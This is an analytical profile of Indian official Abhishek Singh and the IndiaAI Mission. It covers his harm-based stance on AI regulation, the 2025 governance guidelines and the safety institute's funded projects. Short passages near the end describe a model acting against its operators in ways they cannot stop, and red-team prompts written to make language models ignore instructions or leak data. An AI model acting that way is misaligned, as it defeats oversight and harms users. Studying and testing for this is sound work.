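# Abhishek Singh, the IndiaAI Mission and his public position on AI safety

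## Singh's post, its powers and his departure in 2026

Abhishek Singh is an Indian civil servant who ran the IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government's main programme for artificial intelligence, until the spring of 2026. The mission pays for computing power, datasets, Indian-built AI models, training, startups and safety tools. In speeches and interviews between 2023 and 2026, Singh repeatedly argued that the law should address the harm AI does rather than regulate the technology itself, that India should develop its safety tools through a network of institutions coordinated by a small IndiaAI Safety Institute, and that countries with computing power and data should share them with countries that lack them.

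Governments discussed AI safety at international summits at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, in Seoul in 2024 and in Paris in 2025. India hosted the next one, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026.

Singh spoke about all of this as an official, and the weight of his statements depends partly on what his job allowed him to do.

### From MyGov to IndiaAI

Singh joined the Indian Administrative Service (IAS) in 1995. IAS officers are generalists who fill most of the senior posts in India's central and state governments. Each belongs to the "cadre" of a state but may spend long periods on loan to the central government. Singh's cadre is Nagaland, in the north-east. He studied mechanical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur and later took a master's degree in public administration at Harvard.

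Singh's run of digital posts began in October 2019. He was secretary of the Agricultural Scientists Recruitment Board when the Appointments Committee of the Cabinet, which decides senior postings, made him chief executive of MyGov, the government's online platform for citizens, according to Business Standard's *Abhishek Singh new MyGov CEO*. Tech Observer's *Abhishek Singh, IndiaAI chief, named NTA Director General in reshuffle* reports that Singh gave 2 October 2019 as the start of what he called his second stint at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY).

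Singh moved to the National e-Governance Division, which helps other ministries put their services online, under an order of 23 February 2022. The move gave him the rank of additional secretary, and he continued to run Digital India Corporation, the company that contains the division (Elets eGov, *Abhishek Singh*, 2022). He also ran Karmayogi Bharat, which trains civil servants, for a time.

The start date of Singh's IndiaAI job is less clear. The Government of Nagaland's *Civil List of IAS officers of the Nagaland Cadre as on 01.04.2024* (2024) still lists him as chief executive of the National e-Governance Division, three weeks after the Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission. A biography from SEMICON India, the semiconductor trade show, dates his earlier digital posts to between 2019 and 2024 and lists him as already at IndiaAI. He therefore probably took over in 2024, after the beginning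 of April, though civil lists can lag and Singh often held several jobs at once. Either way, he headed the funded mission for two years at most. Anything he said about AI in 2023 was as head of the e-governance division.

Singh took up his last MeitY post on 21 April 2025 as the 18th director general of the National Informatics Centre (NIC), the agency behind more than 7,000 online government services, according to its journal Informatics. He remained additional secretary and chief executive of IndiaAI, so he held three jobs for his last eleven months at the mission. On paper, the NIC was his main post and the additional secretaryship an "additional charge", the Indian term for a second job that an officer does alongside the first, according to Indian Bureaucracy's *Abhishek Singh IAS appointed as DG- National Informatics Centre (NIC)*.

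### A division of a government company

Singh's unit is formally called the IndiaAI Independent Business Division. It has no founding statute. It is one of seven divisions of Digital India Corporation, a not-for-profit company that MeitY set up under Section 8 of the Companies Act, which covers companies with charitable or public purposes. Singh had already run two of the other divisions, the e-governance division and MyGov, as well as Digital India Corporation itself. The corporation's *Organization Profile* describes a plan to recruit from both government and the market, which is presumably much of the appeal of using a company.

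Although the division is called "independent", the Press Information Bureau's official summary of the programme, *Transforming India with AI* (2025), places it "under" the ministry. The division also drew some of its staff from elsewhere in the company. Inc42's *Bhashini CEO Amitabh Nag Gets Additional Charge As Director Of IndiaAI* reported that in March 2025 Nag, who headed the company's translation division, Bhashini, took additional charge of IndiaAI's datasets platform and its applications programme.

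The Cabinet approved the mission in March 2024 with Rs 10,371.92 crore to spend over five years. A crore is ten million, so this is 103.72 billion rupees, or a little over 1.2 billion US dollars. That comes to roughly 240 million dollars a year, a large sum for an Indian technology programme and a small one beside what the leading AI companies spend. The money goes to seven "pillars", which PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem* sets out:

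- Compute Capacity: a shared pool of at least 10,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, plus a marketplace for AI services.
- Innovation Centre: Indian-built foundation models, meaning large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Twelve teams had won support by the end of 2025.
- Datasets Platform: a single place where startups and researchers can find non-personal data. It now runs under the name AIKosh.
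- Application Development Initiative: AI applications for problems that ministries, state departments and other institutions put forward.
- FutureSkills: more AI courses at universities, and data and AI laboratories in smaller cities.
- Startup Financing: funding for young AI companies.
- Safe and Trusted AI: Indian tools for responsible AI, self-assessment checklists for developers, and guidelines.

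Six of the mission's seven pillars are about producing or spreading AI. The seventh covers safety, and the Cabinet described its purpose as providing guardrails for the "responsible development, deployment, and adoption" of AI. Singh approached safety from within a programme whose main purpose was to build an industry.

### What the chief executive could decide

According to the announcement of the Cabinet's decision, the division is responsible for implementing the mission. The announcement does not list what the division's chief executive may sign alone, so the limits of that authority have to be inferred from who made which decisions.

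The largest decisions were made well above Singh's level. The Cabinet, chaired by the prime minister, set the total budget, the seven pillars and the minimum number of GPUs, and a chief executive could hardly have added a pillar or raised the budget on his own authority. The Appointments Committee decided who held his job. Within MeitY, the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, was responsible for policy, and the ministry's secretary, its most senior civil servant, ranked between the minister and Singh.

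In April 2026, just after Singh's departure, the government formed an inter-ministerial body under Vaishnaw, called AIGEG, to develop and oversee India's position and strategy on AI governance, according to Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw*. The India AI Governance Guidelines, the non-binding framework that MeitY published in November 2025, had proposed such a body. Although AIGEG was formed after Singh's tenure, its role fits the other evidence that ministers set India's position and IndiaAI runs programmes.

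Singh still had considerable power. A chief executive in his position runs the calls for proposals, negotiates with suppliers, finds partner institutions and sets the pace. In a new programme, this work determines much of what exists after two years. He probably needed approval from above for the larger contracts and grants.

His other post, as additional secretary, was at least as important. In it he oversaw artificial intelligence, emerging technologies, cyber security and digital skilling for the whole ministry, according to SEMICON India. Unlike most heads of government programmes, he could therefore advise on a policy while officials were still drafting it and then carry it out at IndiaAI, though he did not have the final say.

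### Reading an official's speeches

A serving IAS officer's speech about the government's approach to AI is primarily evidence of what that approach is. The service's conduct rules forbid officers to criticise current or recent government policy in public. An officer who disagreed with MeitY's line on AI regulation could keep quiet or argue inside the ministry, but could not say so at a conference. We can therefore infer little about what policy Singh himself would have chosen from his public agreement, and almost nothing from the absence of public dissent.

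Singh helped to shape the policies he defended, so he was more than a mouthpiece, and some of the government's views may have been his first. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a view began with him or with the government. The best available signs of personal conviction are points he emphasized repeatedly in different settings and arguments that went further than the official text required.

Singh's personal interest in voice technology is hard to separate from the duties of his post. In 2025 he told TIME that a farmer should be able to ring a toll-free number and ask what to do for a crop. In March of that year, at the AI Bharat Expo, he asked entrepreneurs to build a voice-enabled language model for citizens. In his message to readers in the July 2025 issue of Informatics, he wrote that complicated interfaces, poor digital skills or language barriers may hold back 500 million Indians.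 He seems to have cared about this concern, since he raised it in all three places. But the International Institute of Communications' *Abhishek Singh* lists Bhashini, the government's language-technology programme, among his responsibilities at MeitY, and promoting it was part of his job.

The farmer's telephone call comes from TIME's profile of Singh for its 2025 TIME100 AI list, an annual list of the hundred most influential people in AI. Deccan Herald's *Who are persons of Indian origin in Time’s 2025 list* (2025) counts six people from the Indian subcontinent or its diaspora on the list, including Singh. TIME described the mission as "a seven-pillar strategy to bring the country to the technological frontier", as quoted in Priyadarshini's *India’s Abhishek Singh Named in TIME100 AI 2025 for Leading IndiaAI Mission* (2025).

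According to Priyadarshini, the magazine credited Singh mostly with getting things done. He had secured 35,000 GPUs for cheap rental through deals with industry, brought in the Gates and Wadhwani foundations to help the mission find staff and skills, and built coalitions that got him past bureaucratic obstacles. Singh said the work had moved at an "unprecedented pace" by the standards of his three decades in government. Indian coverage of the listing mentions ethical AI as one of the mission's aims but cites no particular achievement in that area. The listing is decent evidence that outsiders saw him as an effective administrator, but it is not much evidence of whether his ideas about safety were good.

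### The transfer and the succession

On 31 March 2026 the Appointments Committee moved Singh out of MeitY to become director general of the National Testing Agency, which runs India's national entrance examinations under the Ministry of Education. The committee named nobody to replace him.

Business Today (2026) noted that the order came a month after the AI Impact Summit, which had drawn criticism over logistics and security. Officials had also asked Galgotias University to leave the summit's exhibition after it presented a Chinese-made robot dog as its own work. Tech Observer also questioned the timing but reported that no official document seen by the media connected the transfer with the summit.

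Ordinary reasons could explain Singh's move. The order covered a batch of senior appointments across several ministries. Singh had been at MeitY for more than six years, and the government's personnel guidelines limit the length of many such postings so that officers move on. He was also due for promotion. In February he had joined the panel of officers considered fit for the rank of secretary, according to *Abhishek Singh of IndiaAI Mission named director general of National Testing Agency* (2026), and the committee temporarily upgraded the testing agency post so that he could hold it at that rank and pay. The summit may still have played some part, but the case for a link rests only on timing, and the promotion makes it unlikely that the move was a punishment.

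The government then divided his jobs among several people. V.T.V. Ramana, until then the NIC's chief information security officer, became its director general on 8 April (Informatics, *Shri V.T.V. Ramana takes over as Director General of NIC*, 2026). Priyank Bharti, an IAS officer from the Punjab cadre, later became additional secretary at MeitY, with additional charge of the NIC, according to *Priyank Bharti appointed MeitY Additional Secretary, NIC DG*.

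The post of IndiaAI chief executive stayed empty longest, for about two months, until the government gave it to Saurabh Vijay, as Indian Mandarins' *UIDAI CEO gets additional charge of CEO AI Mission* (2026) reported on 2 June. Vijay, an IAS officer of the 1998 batch, holds it as an additional charge alongside his main job, running the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which issues the Aadhaar identity number. On 5 June the mission announced that he had joined and that Sudeep Shrivastava, a joint secretary at MeitY, had become its chief operating officer, according to Asianet Newsable (2026).

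Singh both ran the mission and oversaw AI policy as an additional secretary at MeitY. Vijay has no such post there, and the mission's closest tie to the ministry's own staff is now Shrivastava, who is two grades below a secretary.

Singh was still director general of the testing agency in mid-September 2026, when he set out a plan to offer India's examination system to other countries as a "digital public good" (Hindustan Times, *NTA aims to export Indian exam system as global ‘digital public good’*, 2026).

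## Regulating the harm and not the technology

For about two years, whenever someone asked Singh about AI law, he said the state should act where an AI application hurts people and leave the technology itself alone. His position is known mostly from reporters' accounts of panels and conferences, so the wording is loose and readers have to infer some of his reasoning.

### From one global framework to sector regulators

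At the Global Technology Summit in Delhi in December 2023, Singh, then head of the e-governance division, called for a single global policy on AI, according to ThePrint's *Global framework required to leverage the opportunities of AI, says MeitY official* (2023). He wanted governments to combine the common elements he saw in the G7's Hiroshima process, the G20 declaration, American guidelines and the Bletchley Park summit, with "light-touch regulation". He feared that without an agreed framework, AI might stay with a few companies or countries. He said the Indian government looked at domestic AI rules from the "point of user harm".

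MeitY departed from its light-touch approach in March 2024, when it told platforms to get the government's permission before offering under-tested AI models to Indian users. It dropped the requirement two weeks later after startups objected. That November, Carnegie Endowment (2024) described the government as still building consensus. MeitY was considering amendments to the Information Technology Act of 2000, India's main internet law, because they would take less time than a new statute.

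Singh was more definite at an advertising industry summit in Mumbai on 19 March 2025. He said that the European Union's AI Act was among the most stringent frameworks anywhere, and that India did not share the EU's view "at this stage". India would still regulate, but without "an overarching AI Act just yet", he said, according to Manifest Media's *For AI in India, we don’t feel the need for stringent regulations* (2025). The report also quotes him describing a "no-legal approach". He probably said "techno-legal", the ministry's usual term for building legal requirements into the design of software, since he went on to cite India's digital public infrastructure and its consent-based data sharing.

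In June 2025 he called India's approach "pro-innovation" and again described light-touch regulation to prevent user harm, according to Telangana Today's *India’s approach to AI regulation is pro-innovation* (2025). On 7 October he told a conclave at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras that if an application harms people in some sector, that sector's regulator will deal with it, according to The Week's *To encourage innovation we chose to regulate only harm caused by AI*.

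Singh's test was always user harm, but he stopped arguing for a global framework, and by March 2025 he expected India's own model to set an example for others. In 2023 he had worried that the lack of a framework might leave AI to a few firms, whereas by 2025 he thought regulation might do so. He was no longer making the 2023 argument, although the two views are compatible, since a light international agreement could restrain the largest companies while a heavy national law burdened the small ones.

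### The argument, premise by premise

Singh's case against a general AI law, as of October 2025, runs roughly like this:

1. India's advantage in AI lies in its talent and its startups.
2. Compliance costs would hurt them more than they would hurt big technology firms.
3. Existing law already covers the present risks, such as deepfakes.
4. Sector regulators can handle the rest.
5. So India does not need a general AI law yet.

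As evidence of India's talent, Singh cited a Stanford ranking that put the country first for "AI skill penetration", and he put Indian developers' share of AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub at 24%. Skill penetration measures how common AI skills are among workers, not whether they can build competitive models. In the same session he listed the gaps that the IndiaAI Mission was trying to fill: computing resources, datasets and funding. If those are what hold startups back, sparing them a law will not help much. Singh could fairly reply that a company short of money and chips is least able to pay for lawyers. That seems right to me, but it is an argument for rules that are cheap to comply with, and not obviously for having none.

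Singh's point about compliance costs is stronger. He said at IIT Madras that regulation at this stage "might be giving some advantage to the big tech". Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so paperwork, testing and legal advice cost a firm of ten people nearly as much as a firm of a hundred thousand. But a legislature can scale duties to size. The EU's AI Act sets lower maximum fines for small companies, gives them priority in supervised trials, and puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those trained with the most computing power. Such exemptions don't fully protect small suppliers, because a hospital or bank that has to comply will pass its obligations on to them by contract. Singh's argument is therefore strong against copying the European law wholesale, but weak against a narrow law aimed at the largest developers, most of which are foreign.

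Singh cited the IT Act and the Indian Penal Code as examples of existing law. A new criminal code, the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, had replaced the Penal Code on 1 July 2024, more than eight months before he spoke. The error does not weaken his argument, because the new code also punishes cheating by impersonation, forgery and defamation.

Gaps in existing law are a bigger problem, and the best list of them comes from a committee that included Singh. The committee drafted MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), with an annexure that matches AI harms to the laws that apply to them. For biased hiring tools, it listed the wage code and statutes that protect disabled people, transgender people, and Scheduled Castes and Tribes. Apparently, none of these would cover a tool that screened out applicants by religion. For personal data used in training without consent, the committee cited the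 Digital Personal Data Protection Act, but noted elsewhere that the Act was not yet in force. Singh's side can reasonably answer that Parliament can amend a particular law without writing a general one. But someone has to find the gaps first, and the committee called a comprehensive review an "urgent need".

The premise about sector regulators holds much better in some sectors than in others. Singh assigned finance to the Reserve Bank of India, which licenses, inspects and fines banks, and healthcare to the Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR), which is mainly a research body. The committee counted the ICMR among "sectoral regulators and bodies" but cited only its ethical guidelines, which call for bias audits and independent ethics review. The ICMR probably could not keep a product off the market. The Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation, India's drug regulator, has that power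 over medical devices, but neither Singh's remarks nor the committee's illustrative list of sector regulators included it.

Some harms have no obvious sector. At the same IIT Madras event, the institute's Centre for Responsible AI released a report on how algorithms manage gig workers and the problems of fairness, transparency and dignity this raises. Ministries and state governments oversee labour, but it has no regulator like the Reserve Bank. The best defence of sector-led regulation is that a misread scan and a wrongly refused loan have little in common, and that people who know hospitals or banks will judge them better than a new AI authority would.

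### Certification comes before harm

In Mumbai, Singh also compared AI with road traffic. He said that just as vehicles need certification and drivers need licences, regulators would evaluate AI tools before deployment, especially in high-risk areas such as healthcare.

This is hard to reconcile with regulating only harm, because an inspector certifies a car before it has caused any. If "harm" means damage that has already happened, which is the natural reading of Singh's October remarks, then regulating only harm rules out evaluation before deployment. If it also means likely damage, the two statements are consistent, but Singh's position is then much closer to Europe's. Most of the EU Act's requirements also apply to particular uses, such as hiring or credit scoring, and become stricter as the risk increases. The main differences are that Europe put the duties into one binding law and added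 duties for general-purpose models themselves.

The comparison is also awkward because, taken seriously, it favours a common law for AI with sector rules on top. India certifies vehicles under a general statute, the Motor Vehicles Act, whatever they carry. An ambulance's brakes, for example, don't need the health regulator's approval.

Jitin Prasada, the junior minister for electronics and IT, made two similar claims to the upper house of Parliament in December 2025. He said the Guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". He added that they create no independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies and rely on existing laws, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025). The Guidelines are not binding, so the first claim holds only in sectors where another law already restricts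 deployment.

### A diagnostic tool and a general-purpose model

Medicine is one of those sectors. India has treated diagnostic software as a medical device since 2020, so a startup that makes software to detect tuberculosis in chest X-rays, for example, generally needs a licence from the drug authorities. A regulator can therefore examine the tool before it is used on patients. If it later misses a case, the patient may have a claim under consumer law. Singh's approach works here because an older law already regulates the product before it causes harm.

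The law has a gap even in this case. India bans tests that reveal the sex of a foetus, to prevent sex-selective abortion. The Guidelines committee warned that people could misuse AI models that read radiology images to determine the sex, and asked for a review of the ban with such models in mind.

Suppose criminals use one general-purpose chatbot to write phishing messages to bank customers, invent medical advice and draft fake government notices. The Reserve Bank can order banks to strengthen their defences, police can look for the fraudsters, and CERT-In, the national cybersecurity team, can collect incident reports. But no sector regulator is naturally responsible for the developer, and each sees only part of the damage. The committee acknowledged "the absence of a nodal regulator for emerging technologies".

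The developer's liability is uncertain too. Section 79 of the IT Act shields intermediaries from liability for unlawful content that they merely carry for others. The committee thought that this immunity probably would not cover many systems that generate content, and wanted an amendment to settle who is liable for what. Singh's scheme also gives nobody the clear job of ordering a developer to repair a model. A defender of his position could say that the criminals did the harm and the law should pursue them, but when the same weakness in a model helps thousands of strangers commit fraud, repairing the model is likely to be far cheaper than catching them all.

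### What the Guidelines prescribe

MeitY released the Guidelines on 5 November 2025, a month after Singh's speech to IIT Madras. IIT Madras professor Balaraman Ravindran chaired the drafting committee, which MeitY had formed in July to review more than 2,500 responses to an earlier draft. Singh was a member of the committee, so the document's agreement with him is not independent support for his position. In their central sentence, which is very close to Singh's own formula, the Guidelines state that India's general approach is to govern AI applications through sector regulators "and not to regulate the underlying technology itself". The committee saw no need for a separate AI law "at this stage".

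The text opens with seven principles, or "sutras", adapted from a Reserve Bank committee's report on AI in finance: trust, people first, innovation over restraint, fairness and equity, accountability, understandable design, and safety with resilience and sustainability. The third gives innovation priority over caution when other things are equal, but does not specify which takes priority when they are not.

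The drafting committee also proposed an AI Governance Group, chaired by the government's principal scientific adviser, to coordinate policy across ministries. A separate committee of technical and policy experts would advise the group, and the IndiaAI Safety Institute would provide testing and technical advice. Sector regulators would remain responsible for enforcement. The drafting committee told them to concentrate on "real and present harm" or threats to life and livelihood, and to avoid mandatory approvals and licences "unless deemed necessary". That exception leaves room for Singh's certification of high-risk tools, but each regulator would decide whether to require it.

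Companies would begin with voluntary measures such as transparency reports, self-certification and audits, some of which might later become mandatory. The government could reward companies that adopt them with public endorsement or access to regulatory sandboxes, where firms test products under relaxed rules. The committee proposed a national database of AI incidents, to which companies could report without fear of penalties. It also proposed that each party's liability depend on its role, the level of risk and whether it took due care.

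The Guidelines go further than Singh's speeches in two ways. The committee wanted clear obligations for those who develop AI models as well as for those who deploy them. It also listed loss of control over AI systems among the main risks, and proposed human oversight at critical points and automatic circuit breakers where machines act too fast for people to follow. These are requirements on how a system is built, and they only work if they are in place before harm occurs.

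LexisNexis' *India’s new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025) described the text as significantly revised from the January draft. Ravindran defended the hands-off approach. V. Kamakoti, the director of IIT Madras, had described the aim more cautiously at the October conclave, as drawing a "thin line" with rules that prevent misuse and "will not kill the technology".

S. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary and Singh's superior, defended the same policy on somewhat different grounds. At the launch he said that the government had deliberately avoided prescriptive regulation at this stage, according to Mondaq's *MeitY releases India AI Governance Guidelines with deliberate focus on enabling innovation*. In December he said that India already had many laws and that he was inclined to avoid a new one "unless you absolutely have to", as quoted in The Week's *Govt prefers existing laws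 over new regulations to govern AI*. While Singh argued from competition with big technology firms, Krishnan's argument was closer to an administrator's general reluctance to legislate, which is easier to give up when circumstances change.

### Binding rules on AI content

The government adopted binding rules on one AI problem while Singh was still in office. On 10 February 2026 MeitY amended the rules for online platforms to cover "synthetically generated information", with effect from 20 February. The term covers audio and visual material created or altered by computer so that it appears real, according to Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas' *Summary Note* (2026). Users and platforms must label such material, according to LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026). Platforms must also take down content within three hours when a court or competent authority flags it. The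 Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) reports that routine editing and good-faith educational or design work are exempt. It also reports a later proposal for labels that stay visible throughout a video.

MeitY made these rules under powers it already had in the IT Act, as Bar and Bench reports in *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content* (2026). That supports Singh's claim that existing law could cover deepfakes. The rules also match his call in Mumbai for labels on AI-generated content, although he had wanted self-regulation first for advertising.

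The labelling rules are harder to reconcile with regulating only harm. A realistic AI video needs a label whether it is harmless or fraudulent, so the duty depends on how someone made the content and how real it looks. The definition covers only sound and images, so the chatbot's phishing messages and invented medical advice fall outside it if they are plain text.

### The line since Singh left

The policy against a general AI law lasted only a few months beyond Singh's transfer. Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that, by late April 2026, officials expected AIGEG, the new inter-ministerial group, to push for a unified legal framework. The framework would apply to every company offering AI tools in India, including developers of language models and chatbots. One official said AI posed different challenges from those covered by the existing rules for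 internet companies.

Krishnan publicly changed his position on 3 July. He said existing law had been adequate for the initial concerns, but "we may need to make a new law" (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). He added that he and Vaishnaw, the minister, had always said they would look at regulation when the time was right, "and it appears that the time is getting right". Vaishnaw had said in June that the IT Act predated the rise of AI and that India might need a new framework. On 23 October, Vaishnaw said that AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

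Singh's departure probably did not cause the change. Krishnan and Vaishnaw, his superiors, had defended the earlier position and were still in their posts when they moved away from it. Krishnan said that the threats had evolved, implying that the premise about existing law no longer held. Singh had qualified his position with "at this stage" and "just yet", so the new position does not contradict what he said. Krishnan's remarks came less than nine months after Singh's October speech.

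Parts of Singh's approach survive. On 8 October 2026, when Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper, he said that legislation alone could not govern AI, called for a "techno-legal solution" and wanted industry to take primary responsibility for the risks, according to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). The paper was promised within a month but had not appeared by 6 December, and MeitY cited developments in advanced AI models as a reason for the delay, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

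## What he meant by safe and trusted AI

Regulating harm only works if someone can detect it, and the IndiaAI Mission's Safe and Trusted AI pillar exists to supply the tools for that. Singh doesn't seem to have defined "safe and trusted" formally, but he used the term fairly consistently to mean that an application's developer had tested it for known faults and dealt with those faults.

Singh explained this most plainly at the Semicon India trade show in September 2025. He said the mission had projects with academic institutions on auditing, ethical frameworks, privacy-enhancing technology and bias detection, according to Outlook Business' *Govt, academia developing AI tools for bias detection, privacy and auditing*. He said anyone building an AI application could use the tools to check that it did not violate AI principles or guidelines. His other regular concern was deepfakes, which people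 often use for misinformation and fraud.

These are harms from AI in everyday use. Frontier AI safety researchers study the most capable models themselves. They ask whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, and whether it might act against its operators' wishes in ways they could not stop. An application can pass all of Singh's tests even if the model it runs on poses these dangers. For example, a crop-advice service might treat men and women alike and protect their data, yet run on a model that would write attack code for anyone who asked cleverly enough.

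A search found no remarks by Singh on frontier or catastrophic risk, although the Guidelines committee he sat on mentioned loss of control.

### The hub and its spokes

India debated whether it wanted a safety institute. Chaudhuri (2024) described two camps in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*. Supporters thought an institute could give the government technical skills it lacked and keep rich countries from setting global norms alone. Sceptics in industry and government feared another regulator, and some asked whether India was considering the idea only because the West wanted it to. Chaudhuri, then director of the think tank Carnegie India, suggested a network of existing laboratories and communities, perhaps based at a leading technology university, that would stay out of regulation.

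In December 2024 Derek O'Brien, an opposition member of the upper house, asked whether the institute would advise rather than regulate, and how the government would choose its members. MeitY's reply, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), describes the mission's pillars at length and mentions a consultation on the institute's scope and operating model, but answers neither question.

Vaishnaw announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute at the end of January 2025, at an event Singh attended. The event also covered 18,000 GPUs and a call for Indian foundation models. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), the mission would "incubate" the institute, which would do research on Indian datasets and adapt its work to the country's social and linguistic diversity.

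The plan was close to Chaudhuri's, except that the government put the centre of the network inside its own programme. In his October 2025 speech to IIT Madras, Singh described a hub and spoke model in which the spokes are universities, research institutions, industry partners and civil society organisations. The Week quoted him as calling the hub "India AI vision", which looks like a transcription error for "IndiaAI Mission", or possibly "IndiaAI division", since he was speaking remotely. Either phrase would refer to the organisation he ran.

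IndiaAI publishes a call for proposals on chosen themes, and universities, startups, companies and other bodies apply. A committee with technical experts from several fields assesses the applications, and the pillar funds the winning projects. The second call, which opened on 10 December 2024, covered watermarking, ethical frameworks, risk assessment, stress testing and deepfake detection. It drew more than 400 proposals, and the committee chose five, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025).

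The first call had also closed before Vaishnaw's announcement, so every project the mission credits to the pillar came from a call that predated the institute. For about its first twenty months, the institute was largely a new name for work IndiaAI was already funding.

The model is cheap and uses specialists where they already work. A small government office would struggle to hire experts in voice cloning, medical bias and machine learning privacy all at once. But academics on grants have projects to finish and students to supervise, and nobody at the spokes has the job of testing a worrying AI system within days of its release. That matters because the Governance Guidelines call for the institute to provide testing and technical advice, which are standing duties and hard to run as a series of grants.

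British officials examine the most powerful AI models that other people build. The British government created its institute after the Bletchley Park summit, where governments and companies agreed that states would test new models before deployment, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from Carnegie India (Nidhi Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), describes institutes of this kind as testing AI systems for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats. The Indian institute instead pays for tools that developers may choose to run on their own applications, so a developer who expects a bad result can avoid using them. Singh's tools would have much more effect if a sector regulator required their use, as his comparison with vehicle certification seemed to imply.

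### The thirteen projects

MeitY's reply to O'Brien lists the eight projects of the first round, and Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI scales up safe AI efforts with cutting-edge solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025) describes the five that followed in October 2025. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), a government standards body, is a partner in three of them.

| Round | Project | Run by | Purpose |
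|---|---|---|---|
| First | Machine unlearning | IIT Jodhpur | Making a trained generative model forget particular material |
| First | Synthetic data | IIT Roorkee | Generating artificial data to reduce bias in datasets |
| First | Bias in health care | National Institute of Technology Raipur | Reducing bias in medical AI systems |
| First | Explainable AI for security | DIAT Pune, Mindgraph Technology | Making systems' decisions understandable while protecting privacy |
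| First | Privacy-preserving models | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad, TEC | Protecting personal data in machine learning |
| First | Fairness tools | IIIT Delhi, TEC | Assessing whether a model is fair |
| First | ParakhAI | Civic Data Labs | Open-source toolkit for participatory audits of algorithms |
| First | Track-LLM | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, TEC | Transparency and risk assessment for language models |
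| Second | Saakshya | IIT Jodhpur, IIT Madras | Deepfake detection by several cooperating AI agents that can look up information |
| Second | AI Vishleshak | IIT Mandi, Himachal Pradesh forensic services | Detecting audio-visual deepfakes and forged signatures |
| Second | Voice-deepfake detection | IIT Kharagpur | Spotting cloned voices in real time |
| Second | Gender bias in agricultural models | Digital Futures Lab, Karya | Measuring bias and publishing benchmark data |
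| Second | Anvil | Globals ITES, IIIT Dharwad | Attacking language models to find their weaknesses |

Four of the thirteen concern bias or fairness and three concern deepfakes, which fits Singh's usage closely.

In the agricultural project, Digital Futures Lab and Karya are evaluating gender bias in language models for farming, and they intend to release their benchmark data as a public good. A simple test for such bias is to ask a model the same question about a failing crop twice, once as a man and once as a woman, and compare the answers. If the model tended to suggest a bank loan to the man and a kitchen garden to the woman, a developer could try to fix the problem before launch. The farmers' telephone service that Singh described to TIME could have the same bias, and few foreign laboratories are likely to test for it.

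No results from the project appear to be public. The government has described all thirteen as "currently under development", according to Storyboard18.

Anvil comes closest to frontier safety. Penetration testers attack a system as an intruder would and record which attacks succeed. With a language model, they typically write prompts meant to make it ignore its instructions, reveal private data or help with something it should refuse. Such a tool could in principle test the safeguards of a frontier model as well as a bank's chatbot. Finding out whether the model has dangerous knowledge is harder and takes people who know, for instance, which questions about a pathogen matter. Researchers elsewhere have tried to use machine unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge from models, so it could also be useful for frontier safety, but the title of IIT Jodhpur's project doesn't indicate that it has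 this aim.

### What the institute had by late 2026

The Safe and Trusted AI pillar has Rs 20.46 crore (about 2.4 million US dollars) for five years. That is 0.2% of the mission's budget, according to *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report by Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology. Computing power gets 44%. The next smallest pillar, datasets, gets almost ten times as much as safety, and the allowance for overheads and contingencies is five times as large as the safety budget. If all the safety money were split equally among the thirteen projects, each would get less than 200,000 dollars.

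The comparison with compute makes safety look a little more neglected than it is, since GPUs are expensive and building a fairness toolkit mostly means paying a few researchers. The safety teams may also have access to the mission's cheap GPUs. Still, the budget is enough only for small academic projects, and could not support an organisation that regularly tests frontier models.

The mission as a whole has also spent less than planned. It spent Rs 19.24 crore in 2024–25. The government then cut its 2025–26 allocation from Rs 2,000 crore to Rs 800 crore and allocated Rs 1,000 crore for 2026–27, according to the Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026).

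Official statements about the institute's status conflict. In July 2025 the government told Parliament that India "has established" it, according to The Morung Express' *India to host AI impact summit 2026*. In March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described it as already at work. But on 7 October 2026 Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer, said IndiaAI intended to add projects after the "formal constitution" of the institute, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). A week earlier, the Hindustan Times had published an opinion article titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026).

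Most likely, the institute existed as a name and a set of funded projects, and the government had not yet given it a legal form or a settled organisation. A search found no named director, staff count or separate budget for it, and no published evaluation of any AI model.

The search also found no sign that India had joined the international network of AI safety institutes. India attended the Seoul summit in 2024, where other governments agreed to build the network, but did not endorse the Seoul declaration. MeitY told the parliamentary committee that the Indian institute would form partnerships with its foreign counterparts and work towards common standards. MeitY also planned 25 Indian tools and frameworks under the pillar. Thirteen projects may still produce that many, since one project can yield several tools.

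### The case for an Indian agenda

Officials often point out that India does not build frontier models. In September 2026, after researchers at leading AI companies publicly warned of catastrophe, IT ministry sources said India was "not at the frontier end of it" and had no reason to pause its research, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). Like Singh, they focused on applications for India's own people.

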